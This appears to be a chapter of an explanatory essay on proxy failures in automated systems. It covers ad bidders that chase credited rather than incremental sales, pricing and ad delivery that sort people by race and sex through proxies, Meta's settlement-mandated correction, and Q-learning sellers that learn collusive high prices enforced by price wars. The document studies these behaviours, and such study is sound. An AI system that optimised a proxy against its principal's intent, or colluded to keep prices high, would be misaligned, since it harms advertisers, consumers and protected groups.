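An attribution rule determines whether an ad gets credit for a sale. According to Haus, a company that runs advertising experiments, one common setting on Meta is "7-day click, 1-day view". It credits an ad if the buyer clicked on it in the past seven days or saw it in the past day. Rijo (2026) points out in *Explaining incrementality* that attribution rules divide credit among the ads that came before a purchase without testing whether the purchase would have happened without them. If the bidder's predictions are based on credited sales, they don't account for this either.

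### Two customers

Suppose a sale is worth $100 to an advertiser, and the attribution rule credits the ad with every purchase by someone who saw it.

| | Person A | Person B |
|---|---|---|
| **Chance of buying with the ad** | 20% | 5% |
| **Chance of buying without the ad** | 19% | 1% |
| **Value of credited sales per ad** | $20 | $5 |
| **Value of incremental sales per ad** | $1 | $4 |

With μ at 1, a bidder paid on attributed sales bids $20 for A and $5 for B. But the ad raises A's chance of buying by only one percentage point and B's by four, so showing it is worth $1 for A and $4 for B. Perhaps A has already put the product in a shopping basket, which is an excellent predictor of a purchase but also means that the ad can add little to A's chance of buying.

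Suppose the advertiser can reach 1,000 people like A and 1,000 like B, and every ad costs $3. Advertising to each group then costs $3,000. The first group produces 200 credited sales, at a cost of $15 each, and the second produces 50, at $60 each. But only 10 of the first group's sales would not have happened without the ads, compared with 40 of the second's, so each extra sale costs $300 in the first group and $75 in the second. The advertiser loses $2,000 on the first group and makes $1,000 on the second.

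Setting a target cost per sale doesn't correct this. If the advertiser asks for an average of $20, the bidder initially offers $4 for A and $1 for B, and at a market price of $3 it wins only people like A. Those sales cost $15 each, which is below the target, so the bidder can raise μ. Once μ passes 3, it can also buy ads for people like B, and 500 of those ads bring the average up to $20. The campaign then meets its target exactly, with 225 credited sales for $4,500. But only 30 of those sales are incremental, so each extra sale costs $150, which is $50 more than it is worth.

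These results depend on the numbers chosen. If A had only a 10 per cent chance of buying without the ad, the ad would be worth $10 for A, and the bidder would be right to prefer A. *Incentive Misalignments in Programmatic Advertising* (Frick, Belo and Telang, 2023) shows with a theoretical model that the advertiser and the platform want to reach the same people when likely buyers also respond most to advertising, but that their interests diverge when unlikely buyers respond most.

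### Experiments that withheld the ads

The best-known early evidence is *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness* (Blake, Nosko and Tadelis, 2015), which reports large field experiments in which eBay switched off some of its search ads, partly with random assignment across 210 media markets. Ads on searches for eBay's own name had no measurable short-term benefit, which is unsurprising because someone who searches for "eBay" is already on the way there and can click the ordinary link. On other searches, the average return was negative because most of the money went on frequent buyers whose behaviour the ads didn't change. Overall returns were a fraction of what non-experimental methods suggested. The experiments tested a company's ad spending rather than the behaviour of a learning bidder, but they showed that recorded sales can be a very misleading measure of an ad's effect.

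Facebook's experiments come closer to automated delivery. *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement* (Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues, 2018) examined 15 US campaigns that had run as randomised trials in 2015, each with between 2 million and 140 million users. Facebook never showed a campaign's ads to its control group. When one of those ads would have won the auction for a control user, Facebook showed the runner-up's ad instead, as if the campaign had not existed.

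The researchers then estimated the ads' effect without the control group. They compared people who had seen the ads with similar people who had not, using detailed records to adjust for differences. The estimates were usually too high, though sometimes much too low, and in half of the campaigns they were off by a factor of three.

Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022), in *Close Enough?*, repeated the comparison on 663 experiments from late 2019 and early 2020, with over 5,000 pieces of information about each user. They used two statistical methods. Matching compares people who were about equally likely to see the ads, and double machine learning uses separate models of who sees an ad and who buys in order to isolate the ad's effect. The median increases were:

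| Outcome | Randomised experiment | Double machine learning | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Early steps, such as viewing a page** | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| **Middle steps, such as filling a basket** | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| **Final steps, such as a purchase** | 5% | 24% | 64% |

Even the better method estimated the median effect on final steps at almost five times the experimental figure. Both methods did worse on campaigns aimed at people who had probably already dealt with the advertiser than on those aimed at new customers.

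Not all of this error comes from software that favours likely buyers. People who spend more time online see more ads and may also buy more, and competing advertisers affect who sees which ads. So the gap between the columns doesn't measure how strongly Facebook's system prefers people like A.

Frick and colleagues ran an experiment on 208,538 people in a retargeting campaign, which shows ads to people who have already visited the advertiser's website. The control group saw public-service announcements instead. The platform's contract rewarded purchases, and the platform concentrated on people who were more likely to buy anyway. The researchers found no evidence that the ads worked better on these people, and they estimate that the platform's bidding reduced the advertiser's profit.

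Nordqvist (2026) reports in *Ad platforms can target likely buyers without creating the most extra sales* that people in the advertising group were still more likely on average to return to the website and to buy. Retargeting can therefore increase sales even when the bidder spends too much of the budget on the wrong visitors. Nordqvist cautions that the experiment covered one campaign under one payment arrangement.

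Attribution can also direct money to the wrong campaign. The American Marketing Association's *Ad Retargeting is Overrated* summarises an experiment with $5.7 million of a mattress company's Google and Facebook advertising. Ads to new audiences consistently did better than retargeting, although retargeting looked better in the platforms' own figures. The researchers suggest that the discrepancy arises because customers decide slowly. A customer may click on an ad, take two weeks to choose a mattress, and meanwhile see dozens of retargeting ads. If the customer clicks on one of these just before buying, it gets the credit, even if the first ad persuaded them to buy.

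### Bidding on the difference an ad makes

An obvious remedy is to change what the bidder predicts. Lewis and Wong (2022), in *Incrementality Bidding and Attribution*, proposed a way to do this in a paper that they first drafted in 2017, when both worked at Netflix. Their simplest model is:

y = α + βx + ε

Here y is a person's purchases, x is the number of ads the person sees, and ε is chance variation. The baseline α is what the person would buy without ads, and β is the effect of one ad. If v is the value of a sale and m the profit margin, the most that an ad is worth is

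bid = m × v × β

The baseline doesn't appear in this formula. The value of β is 0.01 for A and 0.04 for B, so if the $100 in the example is all profit, the bids are $1 and $4.

Lewis and Wong changed the attribution rule to match. With one ad, the ad's share of the credit for a purchase is β / (α + β). This is 5 per cent for A (0.01 / 0.20) and 80 per cent for B (0.04 / 0.05). These shares of the $20 and $5 in credited sales are again $1 and $4.

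The ad's effect, β, is hard to estimate because bidders and advertisers choose whom to reach. Lewis and Wong therefore propose randomising some bids. A random change in a bid can affect purchases only by changing whether the person sees the ad, so any difference in purchases that follows is evidence of the ad's effect. Random bids cost money, so Lewis and Wong aim to use them only where they would resolve uncertainty about what an ad is worth. Where ordinary correlations agree with the experimental estimates, the bidder can rely on the correlations and accept some bias. The method has to work in live auctions, which number over ten billion a day and allow less than about ten milliseconds for each bid.

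A bidder also needs far more data to estimate incremental sales than to estimate credited sales. By a common rule of thumb for experiments, it takes about 80 people of each type to tell A's purchase rate of 20 per cent from B's 5 per cent. Detecting that the ad raises A's rate from 19 to 20 per cent takes about 25,000 people who can see the ad and another 25,000 who can't. In a small campaign, a poor estimate of incremental sales could therefore lead to worse bids than a good estimate of credited sales.

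Credited sales are also a better proxy for some advertisers than for others. If hardly anyone would buy a new product without seeing an ad for it, almost every credited sale is incremental. Lewis and Wong write that metrics based on clicks and views work well for some advertisers but are far less reliable for others, especially big brands. Rijo reports a May 2026 finding by the measurement firm Measured that platform figures can also understate the incremental value of YouTube ads, by as much as a factor of four.

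### What Meta and Google offered in 2025 and 2026

Meta now sells a version of this remedy. According to Liftlab, a measurement vendor, Meta added "incremental attribution" to its advertising software in April 2025. Advertisers can use it just to count sales differently, or they can make it the campaign's goal, which changes who sees the ads. A Meta vice-president told AdExchanger that the system had learned from thousands of past campaigns (*Meta Hones Its AI-Based Campaign Steering For Brands That Share More Data*). It doesn't run a new experiment for each advertiser.

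Meta cited an average of 46 per cent more incremental conversions (sales and other actions that advertisers want) with its incremental attribution setting than in ordinary campaigns. Search Engine Land's *Meta expands ad attribution tools to boost campaign performance* reports an average improvement of 20 per cent among advertisers who tested the setting. Outside tests have been less consistent. Haus' *Is Meta's Incremental Attribution Outperforming Standard Attribution?* (2026) compares the incremental and standard settings on incremental return per dollar, as measured in controlled experiments rather than by Meta's own counts. From July 2024 to June 2025, campaigns with the incremental setting had 0.80 times the return of standard ones (80 per cent interval 0.58 to 1.10). In the following year the ratio was 1.26 (1.11 to 1.43).

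This looks like a real improvement, but its size is uncertain. In the second period, the ratio was 1.38 for brands that sold only directly to consumers and 1.02 for those that also sold through other channels. Direct sellers made up more of the recent tests, so part of the change comes from the different mix of brands. Haus also sells these experiments, and its customers may not be typical advertisers. The earlier result is still a warning that aiming at the right quantity doesn't guarantee better bids.

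Google has concentrated on making tests cheaper. Its *Strengthen media measurement and ROI clarity with incrementality testing improvements* (2025) announced that an experiment that might once have cost upwards of $100,000 could now run for $5,000, and that tests gave conclusive results up to 50 per cent more often. The savings come partly from a statistical method, described in Google's *About Bayesian methodology in Conversion Lift*, that reduces the data a new test needs by drawing on the advertiser's earlier studies. However, if a campaign works much better or worse than its predecessors, the earlier results can skew the estimate.

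A test with a small budget may still be inconclusive. According to Rijo, results appear only after at least 150 conversions in the group that can see the ads and 65 in the control group. PPC Land, a trade publication, reports that tests Google rates as highly feasible have a 60 to 90 per cent chance of a conclusive result, while those with a low rating have at most a 30 per cent chance. Advertisers can test video campaigns themselves, but have to contact a Google representative to test search ads, the type that performed poorly at eBay.

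### Who gains from the proxy

The same platform often sells the ads, runs the bidder and counts the sales. A generous attribution rule makes the platform's advertising look more productive, which can persuade advertisers to spend more. *In-DSP measurement* (Rijo, 2026) describes measurement by companies that sell campaigns as fast and cheap but seldom independent. In November 2025, the trade bodies IAB and IAB Europe placed platforms' own reports of incremental sales in the weakest of their categories of evidence.

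The advertiser is the principal, but the platform may have a reason to keep a proxy that fails the advertiser. If so, the goal-directed system may be the company together with its software, as with the thermostat and its designers. Platforms also have a reason to improve the proxy, because advertisers may leave if they discover that their ads add no sales. The products of 2025 and 2026 suggest that this pressure has some effect.

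### A learned strategy or an inherited target

Ad bidders clearly meet two of the five premises. Favouring people like A raises the number of credited sales, and it is not what the advertiser wanted.

The premise that the system found its own strategy is much weaker. Engineers wrote the formula that multiplies a bid by the chance of a sale, and someone chose to count every credited purchase. The system learned only which people are likely to buy. The multiplier μ, which adjusts during a campaign, can't explain the higher bid for A because it scales both bids equally. At any value of μ, the bidder offers four times as much for A as for B.

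*Online Bidding Algorithms for Return-on-Spend Constrained Advertisers* (2022) treats the auto-bidder as an online learner whose task is to win as much value as possible within limits on return and budget. If that value is defined by credited sales, learning only makes the bidder better at winning auctions for people like A. Meta's log-trained bidder likewise inherits any error in how Meta values an auction.

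More exploration would not help either. A bandit that showed the ad to both customers thousands of times would record purchases 20 per cent of the time for A and 5 per cent for B, and its estimates would settle more firmly on bids of $20 and $5. It could correct the error only if it also recorded purchases when it withheld the ad, and if its reward counted the difference between purchases with and without the ad.

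ΔP, the chance of an outcome with an action minus its chance without it, shows what the bidder responds to. For sales, the ad's ΔP is 0.20 − 0.19 = 0.01 for A and 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04 for B. For credited sales, it is 0.20 for A and 0.05 for B, because the platform gives no credit when it shows no ad. If A had a 20 per cent chance of buying with or without the ad, ΔP for sales would be zero, but the bidder would still offer $20. The pursuit of credit therefore explains its behaviour much better than the pursuit of extra sales does.

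But an offline model fitted to the same credited sales would also offer $20. Meta's incremental setting doesn't separate the two explanations, although it resembles a test that changes the reward. Ad delivery changes when an advertiser selects this setting, but a recommender would also behave differently if its engineers replaced a model of clicks with a model of viewing time. Advertisers' experiments don't separate the explanations either, because they vary who can see an ad, not how the bidder learns.

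A more informative experiment would run two bidders with the same starting predictions and the same reward, one that keeps learning from the results of its own bids and one with a frozen policy. Under a rule that credits any ad seen in the day before a purchase, the learning bidder might learn to buy very cheap ads in places where people hardly notice them, just before likely buyers make their purchases. If it did so, and stopped when the experimenter removed credit for views, it would have found a way to collect credit through its own actions, which the preference for A over B does not require.

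## Personalised prices and ad delivery that reproduce protected characteristics

Software that predicts who will buy can end up sorting people by sex, race or age, even if its data don't include them. Postcodes, names and browsing histories all carry some information about protected characteristics, the traits that discrimination law covers. That information affects a system's choices only if the groups differ in something that changes the reward, such as how they respond to a price or how much it costs to reach them.

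### A postcode that stands in for a group

Suppose an online shop can charge $20 or $30 for a water filter. Members of a minority have fewer other places to buy one, so the higher price puts off a smaller share of them.

| | Buy at $20 | Buy at $30 |
|---|---|---|
| **Minority** | 60% | 50% |
| **Everyone else** | 60% | 30% |

The pricing software has no data on race, only each visitor's postcode. The minority makes up 80 per cent of visitors from Northside and 20 per cent of those from Southside, and the two areas send the same number of visitors. At $20, the shop earns $12 per visitor in both areas. At $30, 46 per cent of Northside visitors buy (0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 30%), so the shop earns $13.80 per visitor there, but only 34 per cent of Southside visitors buy, so it earns $10.20 per visitor. Software that maximises revenue therefore charges $30 in Northside and $20 in Southside.

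The minority faces an average price of $28, and everyone else faces an average of $22. If the shop had used race directly, it would have charged $30 and $20, so the postcode alone reproduces $6 of the $10 gap. Deleting the postcode might not help much, because a visitor's phone settings or past purchases could carry the same information. But if both groups responded to prices in the same way, there would be no reason to charge the two areas differently, however well the postcode predicted race.

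### How a neutral ad can reach mostly men

When Facebook has space for an ad, it runs an auction that the highest bid doesn't always win. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the score that decides the winner:

total value = bid × estimated action rate + ad quality

The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that a person will do what the advertiser wants, such as click on the ad. Suppose a job ad bids $10 per click, and leave ad quality aside. If the platform predicts that 2 per cent of men and 1 per cent of women would click, the ad scores $0.20 for a man and $0.10 for a woman. Against rival ads that score $0.15, it wins only the auctions for men, so no women see it even though the platform predicts they would click half as often as men.

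Competition can produce the same audience even when men and women have the same predicted interest in the ad. If the ad scores $0.20 for everyone, but rival ads score $0.15 for men and $0.25 for women, it again reaches only men.

Lambrecht and Tucker (2019), in *Algorithmic Bias?*, field-tested an ad for careers in science and technology that was explicitly meant to be gender-neutral. They found that fewer women than men saw it because other advertisers bid up the cost of reaching younger women. According to a summary by the Lazaridis Institute, at a Canadian university, the most expensive group to reach was women aged 25 to 34. A lack of interest among women is unlikely to explain the gap, since women in that test clicked more often than men, as Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) point out in *Discrimination through optimization*.

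Ali and colleagues tested the cost explanation by running one ad on Facebook with daily budgets from $1 to $50 and changing nothing else. The audience went from over 55 per cent men at very low budgets to under 45 per cent at high ones. When the ad could go to anyone in the United States, the correlation between the budget and the share of men was −0.88. An advertiser can therefore skew an ad's audience towards men by setting a low budget.

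They then held the budget and target audience constant and varied the content. An ad for bodybuilding reached an audience that was over 75 per cent men, and one for cosmetics reached an audience that was over 90 per cent women. Most of the difference came from the picture. With no picture, headline or text, the two ads' audiences were 48 and 40 per cent men, respectively.

The differences were also large for job ads, which all ran at the same time and so faced the same competition. Facebook doesn't report the race of an ad's audience, so the researchers used North Carolina voter records to target white voters in some regions and Black voters in others, then inferred race from the region. In the most extreme cases, the audience reached was 90 per cent male and 72 per cent white for lumber jobs, 85 per cent female for supermarket cashier jobs, and 75 per cent Black for taxi jobs.

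Two experiments make it unlikely that viewers caused this, with men clicking on the early lumber ads and the system following their clicks. In one, the researchers swapped the pictures on the bodybuilding and cosmetics ads after about six and a half hours. Within an hour, the proportions of men and women shown each ad had reversed, although neither men nor women had significantly changed how often they clicked.

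In the other experiment, they made stereotypically male and female pictures 98 per cent transparent, so that people saw a blank white square but the file still contained the image data. The ads targeted all US users, yet the audience was about 60 per cent men for the "male" blanks and about 45 per cent men for the "female" ones. The visible versions of the same pictures had almost the same audiences. Facebook's software was evidently classifying each picture and predicting who would like it before anybody responded.

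### The settlement with Meta

In 2022 Meta, Facebook's owner, settled with the US Department of Justice over allegations of discriminatory advertising and agreed to build a Variance Reduction System for housing ads. According to *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (2024), Meta deployed the system in 2023 and later extended it to job and credit ads.

The system compares two sets of shares. A group's eligible share is its share of all the ads that Meta showed, over the past 30 days, to people whom this advertiser could have reached. Its delivered share is its share of the times that Meta showed this particular ad. The gap between them is:

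variance = ½ × Σ |eligible share − delivered share|

The sum runs over the groups. If men and women each have an eligible share of 50 per cent, but men account for 40 per cent of the ad's views and women for 60 per cent, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 10 per cent. For housing ads with at least 1,000 views, Meta had to keep the variance at or below 10 per cent in 91.7 per cent of cases for sex and 81 per cent for estimated race. Meta estimates race from surnames and postcodes.

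While an ad runs, the system raises or lowers its bids to close the gap. A model trained on past data chooses each adjustment using the latest measured variance and a numerical summary of the person who might see the ad. The summary doesn't state the person's sex or race, so the remedy, like the problem it addresses, relies on information correlated with those traits.

Imana and colleagues audited the system from outside. They ran 36 pairs of identical ads for things such as golf, insurance and a hair product, and labelled one ad in each pair as a housing ad, which switches the system on. In all 18 pairs that tested variance by race, it was above 10 per cent with the system off and below 10 per cent with it on. This comparison somewhat favours the system, because the auditors couldn't see Meta's eligible shares and estimated them from the average audience of the ads that had the system on.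 But the raw audiences also changed. The hair product ad's audience was 60 to 65 per cent Black without the system and 43 to 44 per cent Black with it.

When the auditors labelled the hair ad as a job or credit ad instead, its audience was still 55 to 60 per cent Black. Meta had applied the system to those categories voluntarily, without the settlement's targets.

Across all 36 pairs, ads reached 9.82 per cent fewer people on average with the system on, and reaching a thousand people cost 12.02 per cent more. In four of six comparisons for the hair ad, both groups saw it less. Imana and colleagues also tried splitting an advertiser's budget, which reached more people in every group at a lower cost than Meta's system did, so the losses aren't an unavoidable result of balancing delivery.

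The settlement's measure is itself a proxy, and it can improve without giving anyone better access to housing. It counts views instead of people, so in an example from the audit, an ad that 100 men see once each and one woman sees 100 times has no variance by sex. The targets also give small and large campaigns equal weight. In a sample of 32,867 political ads, the largest 19 per cent had 78.9 per cent of the views, so a platform could meet the 81 per cent target for race while leaving most views uncorrected. The auditors showed that the settlement's terms allow this, but they did not show that Meta did it.

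### Experiments and anecdotes about personal prices

The best experimental evidence on personalised prices comes from ZipRecruiter, a job site that charges employers. In *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare*, Dubé and Misra (2023) randomly assigned prices, fitted a machine-learning model of demand to the results, and tested the model's personalised prices in the field. Choosing a better single price would have raised profit by 55 per cent. Personalising it added a further 19 per cent, for a total gain of 86 per cent over profit at the original price.

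Personalisation left customers worse off in total, although over 60 per cent of them benefited, because the average loss was larger than the average gain. For example, if three customers each pay $10 less and two each pay $20 more, 60 per cent are better off, but the group pays $10 more in total. Dubé and Misra add that personalisation may even increase customers' welfare if the measure of welfare gives enough weight to equality. Because the customers were businesses, the experiment provides little evidence about whether such prices would differ by sex or race.

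CCIA, a trade group for technology companies, argues that personalised pricing in practice means discounts for people who would otherwise shop elsewhere, and that these people often have lower incomes. This is plausible for many products. But willingness to pay also depends on the alternatives a person has, and poorer people sometimes have fewer. In the water filter example, the minority pays more because it has no alternative, and it would still pay more if its members were poorer.

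When New York City's council debated a ban on surveillance pricing, it cited a whistleblower's claim about a major ride-hailing app (Smalley, 2026, *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide*). The whistleblower said the app charged people more when their phone batteries were low, because they might have no other way home. If this is true, the app was responding to need, which is a poor guide to income.

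Evidence about consumer prices in live use is much weaker than that from ZipRecruiter. An investigation found that the price of a 55-inch television in Target's app differed by $100 depending on whether the shopper was in the store or in its car park. Kim (2026), in *NYC Council passes ban on 'surveillance pricing' that relies on personal data*, says the price was lower inside the store, whereas Smalley describes a lawsuit over lower prices in the car park, which Target settled for $5 million in 2022. Smalley also mentions a reporter who found cheaper rates for the same New York hotel rooms after making a browser appear to be in Phoenix instead of San Francisco. In both cases the price depended on location, but a programmer could have written either rule in a line of code, so neither is evidence of a learning system.

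Differences in ride-hailing fares between neighbourhoods would also be hard to interpret because the factors that determine fares vary from place to place. According to Microeconomic Insights' *Does Personalized Pricing Improve or Harm Welfare?*, companies such as Uber and Lyft base fares on the length of the journey, the wait for a car, and current supply and demand. Residents of a mainly Black neighbourhood could therefore pay more per mile even if the company used no information about the individual rider. To isolate personalisation, a researcher would have to request the same trip at the same moment from accounts that differ only in their history.

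Companies mostly deny setting personal prices. Delta, JetBlue and Walmart all deny it, and Instacart also says that retailers set the prices on its site (Durbin, 2026, *FTC orders Walmart, Delta and others to share how they use personal*). In late October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, ordered these four and five others, including Uber and Target, to disclose how they use personal data in pricing. Their answers may settle how common the practice is.

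### Bans on surveillance pricing

American legislators are already proposing laws on the practice, which they usually call surveillance pricing, without waiting for those answers. Future of Privacy Forum's *Clean-Up on Aisle Three* (2026) counts over 100 bills on surveillance pricing and related practices in 2026 alone.

Maryland acted first, with a law that took effect on 1 October 2026. According to Venable's *Maryland Leads Wave of State Surveillance Pricing Regulation, with Colorado and Connecticut* (2026), it bars food retailers and delivery companies from using personal data to charge an individual more. On 4 June, Connecticut's governor signed a ban that MultiState's *State Surveillance Pricing Laws Spread as Maryland Leads the Way* describes as covering all retailers. In July, New Jersey banned the practice for groceries and other goods and froze new electronic shelf labels for one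 year, according to PYMNTS's *New Jersey Bans Surveillance Pricing and Freezes Digital Shelf Labels* (2026). California and Connecticut also restrict some pricing tools that use competitors' data, but those laws address collusion.

New York State already requires sellers to display the sentence "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data." Its legislature passed a full ban in June, but Governor Kathy Hochul had not signed it by mid-November. Seattle enacted a ban in October. New York City's council approved one on 12 November by 44 votes to 5, with fines of up to $1,000 per violation, and Mayor Zohran Mamdani welcomed the vote. Congress could override the state laws. In a March framework, the White House asked Congress to pre-empt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens" (DLA Piper, 2026).

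These laws restrict the data used to set a price, while the settlement with Meta set targets for who sees an ad. A broad restriction on inputs can prevent discrimination through proxies. A rule against using race would not affect the water filter shop, but a rule against using personal data might, if a postcode counts as personal data. A chain that sets one price for each of its physical shops could produce the same pattern without any data about individuals.

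Maryland exempts promotional offers and loyalty benefits, and New York City's bill exempts "bona fide" discounts. These exemptions protect the lower prices that CCIA says help poorer buyers. But a shop could list the filter at $30 for everyone and send $10 vouchers to Southside. How far the laws allow this will depend on how courts read the exemptions.

### Prediction without foresight

The water filter example doesn't require software that learns while in use. A bandit running separately in each postcode would eventually settle on $30 and $20, and so would a model fitted to last year's sales, provided the shop had tried both prices in both places. Neither needs to plan ahead. ZipRecruiter's model was also fitted to recorded data.

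Some of these cases are nonetheless clear proxy failures. Nobody told Facebook's software to show lumber jobs to men, and Lambrecht and Tucker's ad was meant to reach both sexes equally, so its delivery departed from what the advertiser wanted. ZipRecruiter's prices are different, because the firm wanted higher profit and the losses fell on some of its customers. It is less certain that skewing the ads' delivery raised the reward, as the premise requires. Ali and colleagues established who saw the job ads, but an audience of 90 per cent men doesn't prove that the ads got more clicks than they would have from a mixed audience.

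The transparent pictures also bear on consequence-sensitivity, because viewers saw only a white square and couldn't respond to the picture. During the researchers' campaigns, the system kept sorting people by the picture anyway, as a habit would. It followed a prediction from past data rather than the results of its own actions. Most of the campaigns lasted only about six hours, so the system might have adapted if thousands of advertisers had used invisible pictures for months.

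Delivery is more responsive to the budget, shifting towards women when the advertiser can afford to reach them. But a fixed bidding rule would produce the same shift, because a bidder with more money wins more of the expensive auctions whether or not it has learned anything.

Learning from live results could also make discrimination worse through error. Suppose women would click on the job ad 2 per cent of the time, as often as men, but the platform starts with an estimate of 1 per cent. Against rivals that score $0.15, the ad never reaches a woman, so the platform never learns that its estimate is too low. Showing the ad to some women at random would correct the estimate. Until then the advertiser loses clicks as well as failing to reach women, so the skew comes from pursuing the proxy badly.

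## Price wars learned as punishment

Calvano and colleagues simulated two Q-learning sellers, each of which could see what the other had charged in the previous round. Each seller's profit therefore depended on how its rival would respond later, which software that predicts the next click or sale doesn't have to account for. The sellers learned to keep prices high and to respond to price cuts with price wars. This is the best-known case of a market algorithm that gives up profit now because of what would otherwise happen later.

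### Why a seller would undercut, and what could stop it

Customers in this simulated market can buy from either seller or from neither. Seller i's sales in a round are

qᵢ = e^((2 − pᵢ)/0.25) / (e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1)

where p₁ and p₂ are the two prices. The 2 is the quality of each product, and the 1 at the end represents the option of buying nothing. Each unit costs 1 to make. The 0.25 measures how different the products are, and a smaller number would make customers quicker to switch.

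At the monopoly price of 1.925, for example, each exponent is 0.3, and e^0.3 is 1.35. Each seller therefore sells 1.35 / (1.35 + 1.35 + 1) = 0.365 units and earns 0.925 × 0.365 = 0.338.

| | This seller's profit | Rival's profit |
|---|---|---|
| **Both charge the competitive price, 1.47** | 0.223 | 0.223 |
| **Both charge the monopoly price, 1.925** | 0.338 | 0.338 |
| **This seller cuts to 1.66, rival stays at 1.925** | 0.412 | 0.200 |

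A seller that undercuts the monopoly price earns an extra 0.074 in that round. If both sellers charge the competitive price in the next round, the seller that undercut earns 0.115 less than it would have at the monopoly price. With a discount factor of 0.95, that loss is worth 0.109 at the time of the cut, so one round of competitive pricing more than cancels the gain.

With a price war of T rounds, a cut doesn't pay if

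δ + δ² + … + δᵀ ≥ 0.074 / 0.115 ≈ 0.65

where δ is the discount factor. At δ = 0.5, the war has to last two rounds. Below about 0.39, even an endless war is too weak, because later losses count for so little.

Punishment is evidence of consequence-sensitivity. A high price alone could result from faulty learning, since the seller may never have discovered that it could earn more by undercutting. But if a price cut would start a price war that made the cut unprofitable, keeping the price high is the right choice for a seller that values later profits. It would stop being the right choice if the rival stopped retaliating.

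### What 1,000 pairs of sellers learned

Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions, each with a new pair of agents. The 15 available prices ranged from 1.43, just below the competitive price, to 1.97, just above the monopoly price. A session ended once both agents' preferred responses to all 225 possible pairs of previous prices had stayed the same for 100,000 rounds. Sessions lasted from about 400,000 to several million rounds, depending on how much the agents explored.

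The average profit gain was 85 per cent, and it stayed between 70 and 90 per cent across a wide range of learning rates and amounts of exploration. The agents seldom reached the full monopoly price. In 28 per cent of sessions both settled on the same constant price, and in another 37 per cent they settled on constant but different prices. In the rest, prices cycled, usually between two pairs of prices.

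To find out whether the agents could have earned more, the researchers held each agent's policy fixed and calculated the best response to it. In about half of the sessions, each agent was playing a best response to the other. In the rest, the agents were usually close to doing so, and across all sessions they lost an average of 0.2 per cent of the profit they could have earned. The profit gain was also 85 per cent in the sessions with mutual best responses, so the high prices didn't depend on mistakes.

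The result was weaker in more complicated markets:

| Market | Average profit gain |
|---|---|
| **Two sellers, main experiment** | 85% |
| **Two sellers, one with half the other's costs** | 76% |
| **Two sellers, 100 prices to choose from** | 70% |
| **Three sellers** | 64% |
| **Four sellers** | 56% |
| **One seller enters and leaves at random** | under 60% |

The profit gain falls with more sellers partly because each algorithm has more to learn. Its table of values grows from 3,375 cells with two sellers to about 50,000 with three and over 750,000 with four, so the same amount of exploration covers it less thoroughly. When Calvano and colleagues let three sellers explore more, the profit gain rose to about 75 per cent.

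Random entry and exit weakened the strategies themselves the most. The agents played mutual best responses in fewer than 10 per cent of these sessions, punishments were mild, and a price cut was often profitable. The threat of a price war therefore explains much less of the high prices in this market than in the main experiment.

### Forcing a price cut

In the forced-deviation test, the researchers made one trained agent cut its price to the level that would earn it the most in a single round. Both agents responded with low prices and then gradually raised them, and the price war usually ended after five to seven rounds. The cut was unprofitable in more than 95 per cent of cases, and on average it reduced the deviating agent's discounted profits by 3 to 4 per cent.

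The punishments were milder than a return to full competition. When both agents had been charging 1.78, for instance, the rival responded to a cut of any size by lowering its own price to about 1.54, still well above the competitive price. Under the demand formula, the best available cut from 1.78 raises profit from 0.323 to 0.355 for one round. If both agents then charge 1.54, profit falls to 0.250 for that round. This is 0.073 below the original profit, a loss more than twice the earlier gain of 0.032.

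After a small price cut, both agents lowered their prices further in the next round before raising them again. A fall and recovery alone wouldn't show punishment, since a system that simply drifts back to its resting point would produce the same pattern. But such a system would have started to recover at once, so it is hard to explain the further cuts this way. The agent that had made the first cut also lowered its price as soon as it regained control, even though its rival had still been charging a high price. Its policy evidently accounted for the coming price war.

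The agents never learned a grim trigger, a strategy that responds to a single price cut with low prices for ever. Since both agents experiment during training, one of them would soon cut its price by accident and trap them both at low prices. The learned policies instead returned to high prices from almost any pair of prices, and in 92 per cent of sessions they did so from all 225 possible pairs.

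### Agents with no future or no memory

When Calvano and colleagues trained new agents with lower discount factors, which weaken the threat of a price war, the profit gain fell steadily, to 16 per cent at a discount factor of 0.35. At that level, by the sum above, no price war, however long, would deter a cut from the monopoly price. Most of the 16 per cent may come from the limited choice of prices, because agents that settle on the option just above the competitive price have a profit gain of about 12 per cent. The gain rose slightly at even lower discount factors, which the researchers think is because the discount factor also affects how fast the agents learn.

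Agents without memory can't punish a price cut, because they can't base their prices on what happened in the previous round. These agents ended up close to the competitive price.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic collusion*, repeated both controls in a market where the products are identical, each unit costs 1, and customers will pay up to 2. Agents without memory almost always settled on a price of about 1.07, the lowest available price above cost. Patient agents with memory earned more than 80 per cent of the monopoly profit. These results held when the agents explored at random, but with another method of exploration even short-sighted agents reached high prices, without any punishment to sustain them.

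The controls are similar to retraining an agent after changing its reward, except that they use new agents. They were worth running because Q-learning doesn't always behave as its discount factor implies, as Krueger and colleagues showed experimentally. Here, the learned prices did depend on whether a punishment could affect the agent's objective. This shows that the training process is sensitive to consequences, but a policy that no longer learns could not make the same adjustment.

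### Sellers that take turns

In *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion*, Klein (2020) tested Q-learning in a market where two sellers of an identical product take turns setting prices. Each responds only to its rival's current price. With seven prices to choose from, 667 of 1,000 runs ended with each seller playing a best response to the other and profits above a competitive benchmark. In 241 of these, the sellers reached the highest possible joint profit.

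In those 241 runs, forcing a seller to cut its price set off a temporary price war that left that seller worse off. In each run, prices jumped back to the monopoly level after a few rounds. The jumps came at different times, so averaging over all the runs made the recovery look gradual.

With 25 prices, mutual best responses almost disappeared. The sellers undercut each other in small steps until one of them raised its price sharply, and then the cycle started again. The same seller always made this costly jump, and the other benefited. Average profits stayed above the competitive benchmark, but one of the sellers could usually have done better by changing its policy. So profits can be high and prices can recover even when one agent's strategy serves it poorly.

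### Price rises that also start price wars

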